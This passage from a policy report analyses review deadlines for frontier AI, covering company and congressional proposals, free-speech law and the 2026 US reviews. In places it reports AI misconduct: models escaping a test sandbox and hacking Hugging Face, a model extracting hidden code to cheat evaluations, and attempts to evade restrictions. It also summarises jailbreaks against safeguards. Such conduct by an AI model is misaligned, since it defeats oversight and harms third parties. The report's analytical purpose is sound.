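| Hassabis, first stage | No, sharing is voluntary | Up to 30 days before release | Not stated |
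| Hassabis, later stage | Yes, a model must pass | Not stated | Not stated |

OpenAI wants Congress to require CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, to evaluate the most capable models before public release. The requirement would begin only once CAISI had enough experts and equipment. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. OpenAI says "developers should be permitted to deploy without penalty" if CAISI runs out of time because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints".

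Without that deadline, CAISI would have a veto in practice, because it could hold a model back indefinitely by never finishing the evaluation. A drafter who does not want the reviewer to have a veto therefore needs such a limit. CAISI's power would still be weaker than the FDA's under the 30-day rule for drug trials, which lets the FDA object as late as day 29. Even if CAISI found something alarming on the first day, the developer could release the model once the evaluation ended.

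CAISI would instead rely on publicity, because developers would have to disclose its findings and how they had responded to them. If CAISI missed the deadline, there might be no finished findings to disclose, and OpenAI does not propose that CAISI complete the evaluation after release. A rule could fix this with little extra burden by requiring the developer to announce that the evaluation was incomplete and to keep giving CAISI access until it was done.

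The phrase "other constraints" is also very broad. If a developer sent the model late, or gave CAISI a version that kept crashing, CAISI might run out of time through no fault of its own. The proposal does not specify when the clock starts or whether a developer's delay would stop it. Congress would have to settle both questions, which matter a great deal under the tower and drug rules.

OpenAI separately proposes that federal agencies ban any system that has not had a recognised safety evaluation from government devices. A model released after a missed deadline might fall under that ban, unless another evaluation counted. A developer with large government contracts would then have a reason to let CAISI finish its evaluation. It is unclear whether the ban would count as a "penalty".

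Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, considers the deadline the central weakness of OpenAI's plan. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026) argues that the requirement would constrain companies least when CAISI was most overloaded, because a model could ship if CAISI didn't finish its review in time. Khan also argues that disclosure and later lawsuits are inadequate for catastrophic risks because neither undoes the damage. Khan does see legitimate value in preventing a single government office from controlling what companies release.

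Khan would either fund CAISI in line with the number of evaluations or give it a time-limited extension when it runs late. An extension would help with a temporary backlog, such as when three companies release models in the same month, but not with a permanent staff shortage. If Congress allowed repeated extensions, the rule would become more like one that requires affirmative approval. Khan sees skilled staff as the main bottleneck. Running tests takes far less computing power than training a model, but the people who can design the tests can earn much more in industry. With only about five leading developers, even a modest number of experts might be able to keep up.

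Anthropic's plan relies mainly on independent evaluators, whom developers would have to engage regularly. A government agency would then look for specific violations, including cases where an evaluator had too little time or access to the models to do the job properly, or where the company's models were found to pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards. The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use.

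A reviewer who runs out of time under OpenAI's plan therefore loses the chance to finish before release, whereas an evaluator who runs out of time under Anthropic's gives the government a reason to act against the developer. Anthropic's plan removes the developer's incentive to rush the evaluator, but it leaves the developer unsure how much time is enough, because nobody has defined it. A developer who allowed three weeks might learn only after release that the agency thought six were necessary. Evaluators can nearly always use more time, as Carpenter's stopping model suggests, so the agency would need some standard for when more testing stops being worthwhile.

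The fixed periods in Anthropic's plan mostly bind developers, who would have 15 days to report a serious incident and would publish a risk report at least every six months. One deadline would bind the government. As a possible safeguard against overreach, Anthropic suggests that the agency should have to go to court for any remedy. In an emergency the agency could act first, but its orders would be "reversed after a set period if a court does not uphold them". If the agency blocked a release and the court did not uphold the order in time, the release could go ahead.

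*Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of its proposals, calls for legal authority to "block or deter" dangerous releases. The framework offers a range of ways to do this and accepts that policymakers could begin with a lighter approach. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) makes the plan sound firmer, describing Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as wanting a federal agency that can block a release from the first day.

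In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that companies at first share models voluntarily for review "up to 30 days before release". Thirty days is the maximum, so a company that shared its model five days before release would seem to comply. Because the review is voluntary at this stage, a company can also release its model before the review finishes.

Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. This is affirmative approval, and Hassabis does not say whether the 30 days would still apply or what would happen when they ran out. If the body could take as long as it liked, the 30 days would be only a performance goal. If a model passed automatically on day 30, an overloaded body would let untested models onto the market.

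Hassabis proposes that the industry pay most of the cost so that the body can afford skilled staff and large-scale computing. This resembles the fees that companies pay for drug reviews, and addresses the staffing problem more directly than a deadline does. It also makes the reviewer dependent on the companies it reviews. Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

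None of these plans would create a board for ordinary AI research. Hassabis's plan would exempt academic models below the frontier, and Anthropic's would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. But the risk reports in Anthropic's plan would cover some models used only inside a company, where much of the riskiest research takes place.

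In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act for comment in June 2026. They wanted feedback before formally introducing a bill, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would require large developers to hire auditors licensed by CAISI at least twice a year, according to *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The auditors would judge whether a company's plan for controlling catastrophic risks was good enough, and CAISI's director could order extra audits.

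Auditing on a fixed schedule avoids part of the deadline problem, because a late auditor doesn't delay a model's release. But a company could release a dangerous model in the months between audits. CAISI would also have to license the auditors first, and if it were slow, even willing companies might be unable to comply with the law.

### Does free-speech law require a deadline?

The First Amendment's protection of free speech may restrict Congress in some of these choices. Courts are suspicious of any system in which people need an official's permission before they speak. If releasing a model or publishing research counts as speech, a law that lets a reviewer leave an application undecided for months may be unconstitutional.

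The main precedent is *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case. Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a state board before showing them. Ronald Freedman showed one at his Baltimore cinema without submitting it, and the state convicted him even though it conceded that the board would have licensed the film. The Court overturned the conviction because the procedure had too few safeguards. The Court held that a censor must license a film or go to court to stop it within a short, specified period, and that the court must decide promptly. The censor must also prove that the First Amendment doesn't protect the film.

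Freedman's rule is close to a default-to-proceed deadline in which the government must sue to object. The Court later loosened the rule for some kinds of licence. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), about licences for sexually oriented businesses, the lead opinion still required a decision within a set time and quick access to a court, but no longer required the city to start the lawsuit. A law could satisfy that version of the rule with a shot clock alone.

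Mark and Scher (2025) apply these cases to AI in *Governing AI R&D*. They are sympathetic to licensing and want it to survive a legal challenge. They argue that if courts treat a licence to release a model as a restraint on speech, the scheme will need clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court and a requirement that the government justify each refusal. Of the company proposals, Anthropic's emergency orders, which would lapse without a court's support, come closest to what *Freedman* required.

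It is far from certain that courts would apply these safeguards to AI models. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, which people write and discuss, but probably not its weights, which are machine instructions that no human can read as an argument. If they are right, a law that restricts only the release of weights might not need a deadline. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

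The safeguards are also unnecessary if the law is content-neutral, meaning that it regulates the time, place or manner of speech and not its message. Courts have upheld several restrictions on software because they targeted what the code did. A government could use the same argument to defend a test of whether a model can break into computers. A test of whether it will write instructions for a biological weapon looks more like a judgement about content, so a court might require the government to show, in addition to promptness, that the restriction was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

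A deadline for the government's decision might not be enough to make a restriction on publishing research constitutional. Mark and Scher examine a scheme in which the government classifies dangerous AI research, as it does with nuclear weapons research, and bans its publication. Courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, about a newspaper's plan to publish a secret history of the Vietnam War, the government lost because it could not show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979 a judge did stop a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after another newspaper printed similar information. A deadline would do little to help an AI research ban that failed the Pentagon Papers test.

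A board that decides whether an experiment may take place is in a different position, because training a model is mostly conduct rather than speech. A government board could probably forbid the deceptive-model experiment more easily than a paper about it, although the team's training code might fall somewhere in between. Courts have also never set how many days count as prompt. A judge might well accept a longer limit for reviewing a model than for reviewing a film, because testing a model for dangerous abilities may take weeks, while a board can watch a film in an afternoon. The First Amendment restrains only the government, so a team could not use it to demand an answer from its own company's review board.

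## What happened in the United States' 2026 reviews of frontier models

In June 2026, while companies were still proposing how AI review should work, the US government began reviewing frontier models under an executive order. The order gave officials 30 days to examine a model but set no rule for what happens when that time runs out. In the same month, the government restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI by other means.

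### A 30-day window with no default

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under this framework, a developer could let officials examine a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government would choose those partners together.

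The government's 30 days come before the partners get the model, although news reports often describe them as coming before public release. If a developer gave the government 30 days and the partners another two weeks, the public would get the model on day 44. The order sets no maximum for the partners' period and no minimum for the government's, so a developer who gave officials three days would comply. If officials have not finished by day 30, the developer can presumably go ahead, because the framework gives nobody the power to object.

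The threshold for a covered model is classified. The director of the National Security Agency sets it according to how good models are at hacking, after consulting other officials. A developer can ask whether a model is covered, but the order sets no deadline for the government to answer.

A further clause states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Another leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. The government therefore could not turn the 30-day review into a licensing requirement, but the Commerce Department could still demand a licence under export law, and it did so ten days later.

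The length of the window resulted from a political fight. In early May, some officials wanted the government to see new models first without being able to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* cites a Politico report that the administration had three camps. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's camp wanted tighter restrictions, former Trump AI adviser David Sacks wanted fewer, and a third camp favoured the voluntary first look that the order adopted.

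Trump was due to sign a draft order with a 90-day review window on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR reports that some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the firm, called the cut to 30 days a "minor win" for the industry, since the rest of the order barely changed. None of these accounts suggests that anyone based the 30 days on how long the tests take. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the review might be too short to find the risks, and that major developers might decline to take part.

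### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defending computer systems.

According to Anthropic, American officials, private testers and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in the weeks before launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour, but Anthropic expected people to find narrower ones.

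At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either version, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both versions for everyone. The letter gave no specific reasons, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

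The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including its older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the finding down, but if it was right, the government had taken a product away from hundreds of millions of people because of an ability that other available models also had.

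Access came back in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. In his letter, which Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* quotes from a Semafor report, he described two weeks of daily talks and wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place". On 30 June he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The controls had lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 had been unavailable to the public for 19.

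Anthropic had done two things to end them. It trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, and it promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help its testers and computing power for joint research. It is hard to tell which mattered more. Anthropic reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, it is odd that the old ones led to a recall. The new filter also blocks harmless requests for help with code more often.

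The government still had influence over Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with officials on which other Glasswing partners could have the model.

### The request to limit GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when the White House Offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy asked the company to release it first to a small group of approved partners. A source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the model on 24 June with Lutnick, who wanted to know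 that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list. Altman told staff that the government was "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026). OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), mentions only that the company had told the government which partners were taking part. OpenAI added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Its own tests had put the model below the level of hacking ability it considers critical.

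CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the company had a green light, and OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official rejected the idea of a green light, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies."

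### Voluntary review or licensing?

The official's description is formally correct for GPT-5.6. Nobody ordered OpenAI to comply, and the executive order disclaims any power to compel it. But OpenAI received the request within two weeks of Anthropic losing its best product without warning, and refusing would have risked the Commerce Department doing the same again. A company in that position may treat a request much like an order, even though it can't appeal a request.

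The word "voluntary" doesn't fit the cases of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because Anthropic needed a licence until Lutnick decided it no longer did. The White House could answer that export controls are separate from the voluntary review, and the order's text supports this. But the distinction made little practical difference to Anthropic, since officials were asking about the same model's safeguards through both channels.

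The evidence of continuing control is weaker. In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the government would have to approve the partner lists for Project Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, one of CNBC's sources said that Gold Eagle, a new government clearing house for software vulnerabilities, would put the White House in charge of these decisions. An official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases". Both statements could be true if officials approve the early partners but leave the public release to the company. Even then, a slow partner stage would delay the public release.

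Critics of the June interventions wanted different things. Sacks feared that restrictions would help Chinese competitors. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that it is "hard to build when there's a moving target" (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*). Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in statute. Many of these critics could have accepted a reviewer with real power if they had known its rules in advance.

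### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went over the framework in Washington with a larger group of companies, but the White House had decided not to publish it.

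Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the 30 days, the government must keep a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it, and log who does. Officials from several parts of the government take part in the review, and no single office is responsible for it.

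That last arrangement would make a default-to-proceed deadline hard to apply. When the FDA says nothing for 30 days, everyone knows which agency's silence lets the work proceed. If five agencies share a review and four have no concerns, the developer needs to know whether the fifth can still hold the model back, and who would notify the developer if it did.

Excluding open models also fits poorly with the purpose of the review. A company can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did within hours, but it cannot withdraw an open one. The case for review before release is therefore strongest for the models the framework leaves out. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies the framework might include open models later.

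Reviews under the framework also come too late to address some dangers. In late July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Because the harm came from an internal test, a pre-release review could have prevented it only if it had started before that test. Officials instead encouraged companies to send models as close to public release as possible, which gives reviewers a realistic product to test but leaves companies to oversee their own internal experiments.

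A White House official defended the secrecy by saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". There is good reason to hide the tests themselves, since a developer who knew them could train a model to pass and an attacker might learn what to look for. That reason doesn't apply to the procedure, and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told the Daily Signal that there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Londoño, 2026) argues that outsiders who cannot see the criteria or results must take the word of the White House and the companies, and may suspect favouritism whichever way a decision goes.

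Secrecy could also reduce participation. Smaller firms may not opt in because they know too little about the framework, according to Semafor. Semafor also quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom-of-information request for a copy. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News reported.

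In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*.

### Later releases

Two large releases followed in early September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company made Fable 5.1 generally available on 1 September and kept Mythos 5.1, its less restricted version, for approved partners. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to selected organisations in its Daybreak programme and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It was generally available through Amazon's cloud service by 8 September, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

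| Model | First release in 2026 | Limit on access | Wider access | Days of limited or no access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 June, vetted partners | Suspended for everyone, 12 June | 26 June, some US organisations | 14 |
| Fable 5 | 9 June, public | Suspended for everyone, 12 June | 1 July, public | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June, about 20 companies | Approved partners only | 9 July, public | 13 |
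| Fable 5.1 | 1 September, public | None at launch | – | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September, selected organisations | OpenAI's partner programme | By 8 September, Amazon's cloud customers | 5 or fewer |

The waits got shorter, possibly because the framework was working, but these figures measure only the time after a launch. They would not show whether a government review before 1 September took an afternoon or 60 days. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Google announced on 21 July that it had given the government early access to a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber. That release date doesn't show how long the review took either. Companies may also have learned to bring models in earlier or to build stronger safeguards first, in which case some of the delay now happens before launch, where outsiders can't measure it. The same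 thing happens when drug sponsors spend months in meetings before they file.

The *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AISI before launch while giving access to comparable US organisations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. AISI can still test the model later, but eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that its findings would then come too late to change the safeguards before launch. Anthropic had used such findings from earlier rounds to improve its defences.

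If American officials asked to go first, rather than Anthropic choosing this order, a short review window would make the problem worse. If US testers used 25 days of a 30-day window, British testers would have five, and if the launch date were fixed and the Americans ran late, they would have none. The practice was not universal, though. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated the day of the launch, includes AISI evaluations of the model's alignment and of how easily people can monitor it.

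Five models from two companies are too few to estimate how long an AI review normally takes. They do show that a government can examine a frontier model and settle a dispute over it in weeks, much faster than the median of 286 days at the veterans' clinics' ethics boards. Carpenter's model offers one explanation, since it predicts quick approval for products with many organised supporters. The AI models had unusually vocal supporters. Anthropic talked to the government every day, and investors and Trump's former adviser complained in public. A university team waiting to train a small deceptive model would have no such support, so the June cases are a poor guide to how long it would wait.

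Outsiders can learn even less from these cases about whether the reviews caught anything. They know of one warning that came after a review, the Amazon report. It may have exposed a hazard that the government's testers had missed, which would mean the review was too weak, or a weakness they had seen and thought harmless, which would mean the recall was a false alarm. To find out which, outsiders would need to compare the report with what the testers wrote before launch.

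### Would a default-to-proceed deadline have changed the June cases?

A default-to-proceed deadline would almost certainly not have changed the outcome for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government had tested the model before launch and had not stopped it, so the release would still have happened on 9 June. The trouble began three days later and involved new information and a different law. The FDA can also halt a trial it earlier allowed to start, and few people would want a reviewer of dangerous technology to lose that power once a deadline had passed.

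Rules about how to halt a released model, particularly a duty to give reasons, would have helped Anthropic more. Copying the FDA's rule for clinical holds would have made the process clearer but might have made the wait longer. The FDA has 30 days to explain a hold, so on that timetable the reasons for the 12 June order would have been due on 12 July, 11 days after Fable 5 returned.

A law could go further and bar agencies from restricting a model that has passed review unless they have new evidence of serious danger. Congress would have to write this into export law as well, or the Commerce Department could ignore it. Even then, the government would have cited the Amazon report as new evidence, and Anthropic would have answered that older models could do the same. They would have been disputing how serious a finding must be, and a deadline can't settle that.

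GPT-5.6 is a closer case because officials wanted more time before a release, which a default-to-proceed deadline is meant to limit. If the order's 30-day window had started when OpenAI first showed officials the model in late May, it would have ended around the time of the limited launch on 26 June. Under a default-to-proceed rule, officials would then have had to object formally or allow the release. But the window covers only the period before trusted partners get a model. OpenAI's partners got GPT-5.6 on 26 June, and the entire 13-day delay came after that, in a stage for which the order sets no time limit, so adding a default to the window as written would not have shortened the delay.

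A better-drafted rule might have set one deadline for public release. Officials could still have objected on the last day, and they probably would have for a model they considered comparable to Mythos 5. OpenAI would then have had a written objection that it could show to a court or to Congress. In June it had only a request from two White House offices and a conversation with a cabinet secretary.

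OpenAI might not have used that right. On the day Trump signed the order, it published a proposal to let developers release a model if CAISI did not finish its review in time, but less than four weeks later it held GPT-5.6 back because officials asked. Similarly, drug sponsors often delay a trial rather than risk a formal hold, and T-Mobile went to court before relying on permits that San Francisco had granted by not responding in time. A company may well keep waiting after the deadline has passed if it has just watched officials shut down a competitor's model and will need the same officials' goodwill for its own next model.

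## Whether a fixed deadline can work for AI research review

A body that reviewed AI research would judge plans to run an experiment, start a large training run or publish a result, rather than finished models like those the government reviewed in 2026. Hardly any such bodies exist, so there are no operating records like the FDA's. The nearest evidence comes from people who test AI models in a limited time.

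### Who reviews AI research now

American universities have IRBs, but those boards review research on people, and the deceptive-model experiment has no human subjects. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) write in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* that universities leave individual researchers to decide whether to publish AI work, license it or work with defence companies. They argue against military uses of AI and offer no survey of university practice, so some universities may well do more. They propose committees that could veto the transfer or use of research that crosses a threshold set in advance, but not the research itself or its publication. Researchers could appeal, but the safeguards listed in the paper don't include a time limit.

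Some companies now review new models before their own staff can use them freely. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes keeping the model out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a team tested it. Research leadership reviewed the team's recommendation before lifting the block. OpenAI has introduced a "blocking alignment evaluation process" before internal use of GPT-6 Astra and similar models. Anthropic's step is a form of affirmative approval, and it was very fast, probably because the company was reviewing its own request.

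Outsiders have begun to look at internal use too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent four weeks on the assessment and plans to repeat it periodically instead of before each release. A late report therefore doesn't delay anyone's work, but the process doesn't stop any work either, and any of the four companies could have left it without the public knowing.

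In government, CAISI and Britain's AISI mainly test models close to release, and the EU's 30-day rule covers tests on real people. None of these governs whether a laboratory may run an experiment on its own computers. No university, company or agency appears to publish a deadline for deciding on proposed AI experiments or how long its decisions take, so it is impossible to say whether AI research review is as slow as ethics review was at the veterans' clinics.

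The closest thing to a default-to-proceed deadline in this field applies to publication. METR sent the four companies a draft of its report one week before it planned to publish. The companies could comment, but METR did not need their approval to publish, so their silence would not have delayed the report. METR did need their approval to release any non-public information about them.

METR (2026) needed OpenAI's communications and legal teams to approve the full text of its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood that the teams would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. Letting the evaluator publish after a week's notice gives a company time to correct mistakes or point out a dangerous detail, without letting it bury a finding by never replying.

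### How long testers get and what they leave unfinished

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Testers often get much less time than that. Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 business days, so a 30-day clock would just meet the standard if testers had working access from the first day.

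| What testers examined | Time | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | Less than a week for two outside testers | Whether low rates of deception were genuine |
| GPT-5, 2025 | Four weeks for METR | Alignment and misuse, which METR did not assess |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | 24 hours inside Anthropic | The most concerning behaviours |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Six hours of expert work to break the safeguards | Whether the final safeguards held |
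| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | Not stated | A reliable measure of ability |

The GPT-5 figure comes from METR's own report. The gaps in the last column have different causes, and more time would fill only some of them.

Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed, and tend to find only the obvious problems. Those problems can still be serious, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) shows. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in only six hours. OpenAI then changed the safeguards and said its own outside testers had confirmed the fix, but AISI could not verify the final version. A review rule therefore needs a second, shorter deadline for checking fixes, like the 10 days that British trial reviewers have after a sponsor replies.

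Anthropic's 24-hour review shows that reviewers can miss a model's worst behaviours when the deadline is very short. The team ran about a dozen quick assessments at once and found no evidence that the model had coherent goals at odds with its instructions. The worst behaviours appeared later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. Anthropic says the review missed them because its automated tester struggled to imitate very long tasks, the small test group used the model in fewer ways than the whole company later did, and the time limit encouraged testers to look for blatant failures.

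Many of the worst behaviours were also rare. Monitoring later found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's outputs. At a rate of one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt. Some kinds of dishonesty occurred in fewer than two outputs per million. At two per million, testers would need about 1.5 million outputs for the same chance. Computers can produce that many outputs quickly, but making the tasks realistic enough is much harder.

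Extra weeks might not have solved the problem METR had in measuring GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled human would need. This model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. Leaving those attempts out gives 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these numbers robust.

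Poor access can waste testers' time. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate the public version of Fable 5 because it refused some test questions or passed them to a weaker model. Better access can partly make up for a short window. If testers can see the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, for example, they need fewer samples for a reliable result. A fair clock would start when testers have everything the rules promise them, rather than when the developer first sends a link.

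### A board that cannot keep up

In an invented example, a board receives 40 proposals on the first of each month and can read 30 a month. Under affirmative approval, the backlog grows by ten a month. After a year, 120 proposals are waiting, and a team that files then will wait four months for the board to read its proposal. After two years, the wait is eight months.

With a 30-day default-to-proceed deadline, no team waits longer than a month, but ten of every 40 plans, or 120 a year, go ahead without the board reading them. The board could automatically object to those ten, as Texas cities did with plats, but the ten teams would still be waiting and the board would have more letters to answer.

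How much this matters depends on which ten plans the board leaves unread. Suppose four of the 40 plans are dangerous. If the board reads in order of arrival, one dangerous plan a month starts unread on average. If it could identify every dangerous plan and read those first, all ten unread plans would be harmless.

A real board would sort less well than that. Suppose it glances at every plan and mistakenly puts nine of the 36 sound ones in the high-risk pile and one of the four dangerous ones in the low-risk pile. It reads all 12 high-risk plans, then has time for 18 of the 28 low-risk plans, which it picks at random. The misfiled dangerous plan has a 10 in 28 chance of starting unread. The table shows how the yearly total changes with the board's skill at sorting, if it always misjudges the same nine sound plans.

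| How the board chooses what to read | Dangerous plans that start unread each year |
|---|---|
| Perfect sorting | 0 |
| One in four dangerous plans misfiled as low-risk | About 4 |
| Half of them misfiled | About 8 |
| Order of arrival, no sorting | 12 |
| All of them misfiled | About 15 |

If the board misfiles every dangerous plan as low-risk, sorting is worse than not sorting, because the board uses nine of its 30 readings on sound plans that looked alarming. Teams could cause this without lying, by learning which descriptions put a plan in the low-risk pile. Choosing at random which low-risk plans to read gives some protection, since a misfiled plan in the worked example still has a 64% chance of being read. If the board instead ranked all 40 plans and always skipped the bottom ten, a team that knew how to rank low could avoid review every time.

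These totals cover only unread plans. The board will also miss some dangers in the plans it reads, as in the earlier cost-of-delay example. Increasing the board's reading capacity by a third would end both the queue and the practice of starting projects whose plans are unread, which no choice of default can do.

### The case for short clocks

AI models change so fast that a slow review can leave a study out of date before it starts. GPT-6 Astra came out ten weeks after the limited launch of GPT-5.6, so a team that joined the four-month queue to study GPT-5.6 would begin after its successor had arrived. The study might still teach something about methods, but it would come too late to help OpenAI fix GPT-5.6 before replacing it. METR expected its own findings to date quickly too. It judged that agents inside the four companies could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but could not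 make them hard to shut down, and it expected this to change substantially within months.

While the university team waits for approval to test whether monitoring software can catch a deceptive model, companies continue to rely on that kind of software. A board that delays the experiment to avoid one risk may therefore prolong another that is outside its responsibility. Drug trials are different because patients outside the trial usually aren't taking the untested drug.

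Many AI experiments are also small and easy to stop, since a team that trains a modest model on its own computers can switch it off and delete it. Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview supports starting early with close monitoring, because monitored use revealed problems that the first test had missed. The company changed the training several times in response, and nearly all the significant incidents involved earlier versions. It was still uneasy about discovering the problems through use, and wrote that such a surprise "sets a concerning precedent".

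### The case against them

The argument that relies on stopping a project early fails when the work leaves the laboratory, for example when a team publishes a model's weights or usable instructions for a dangerous capability.

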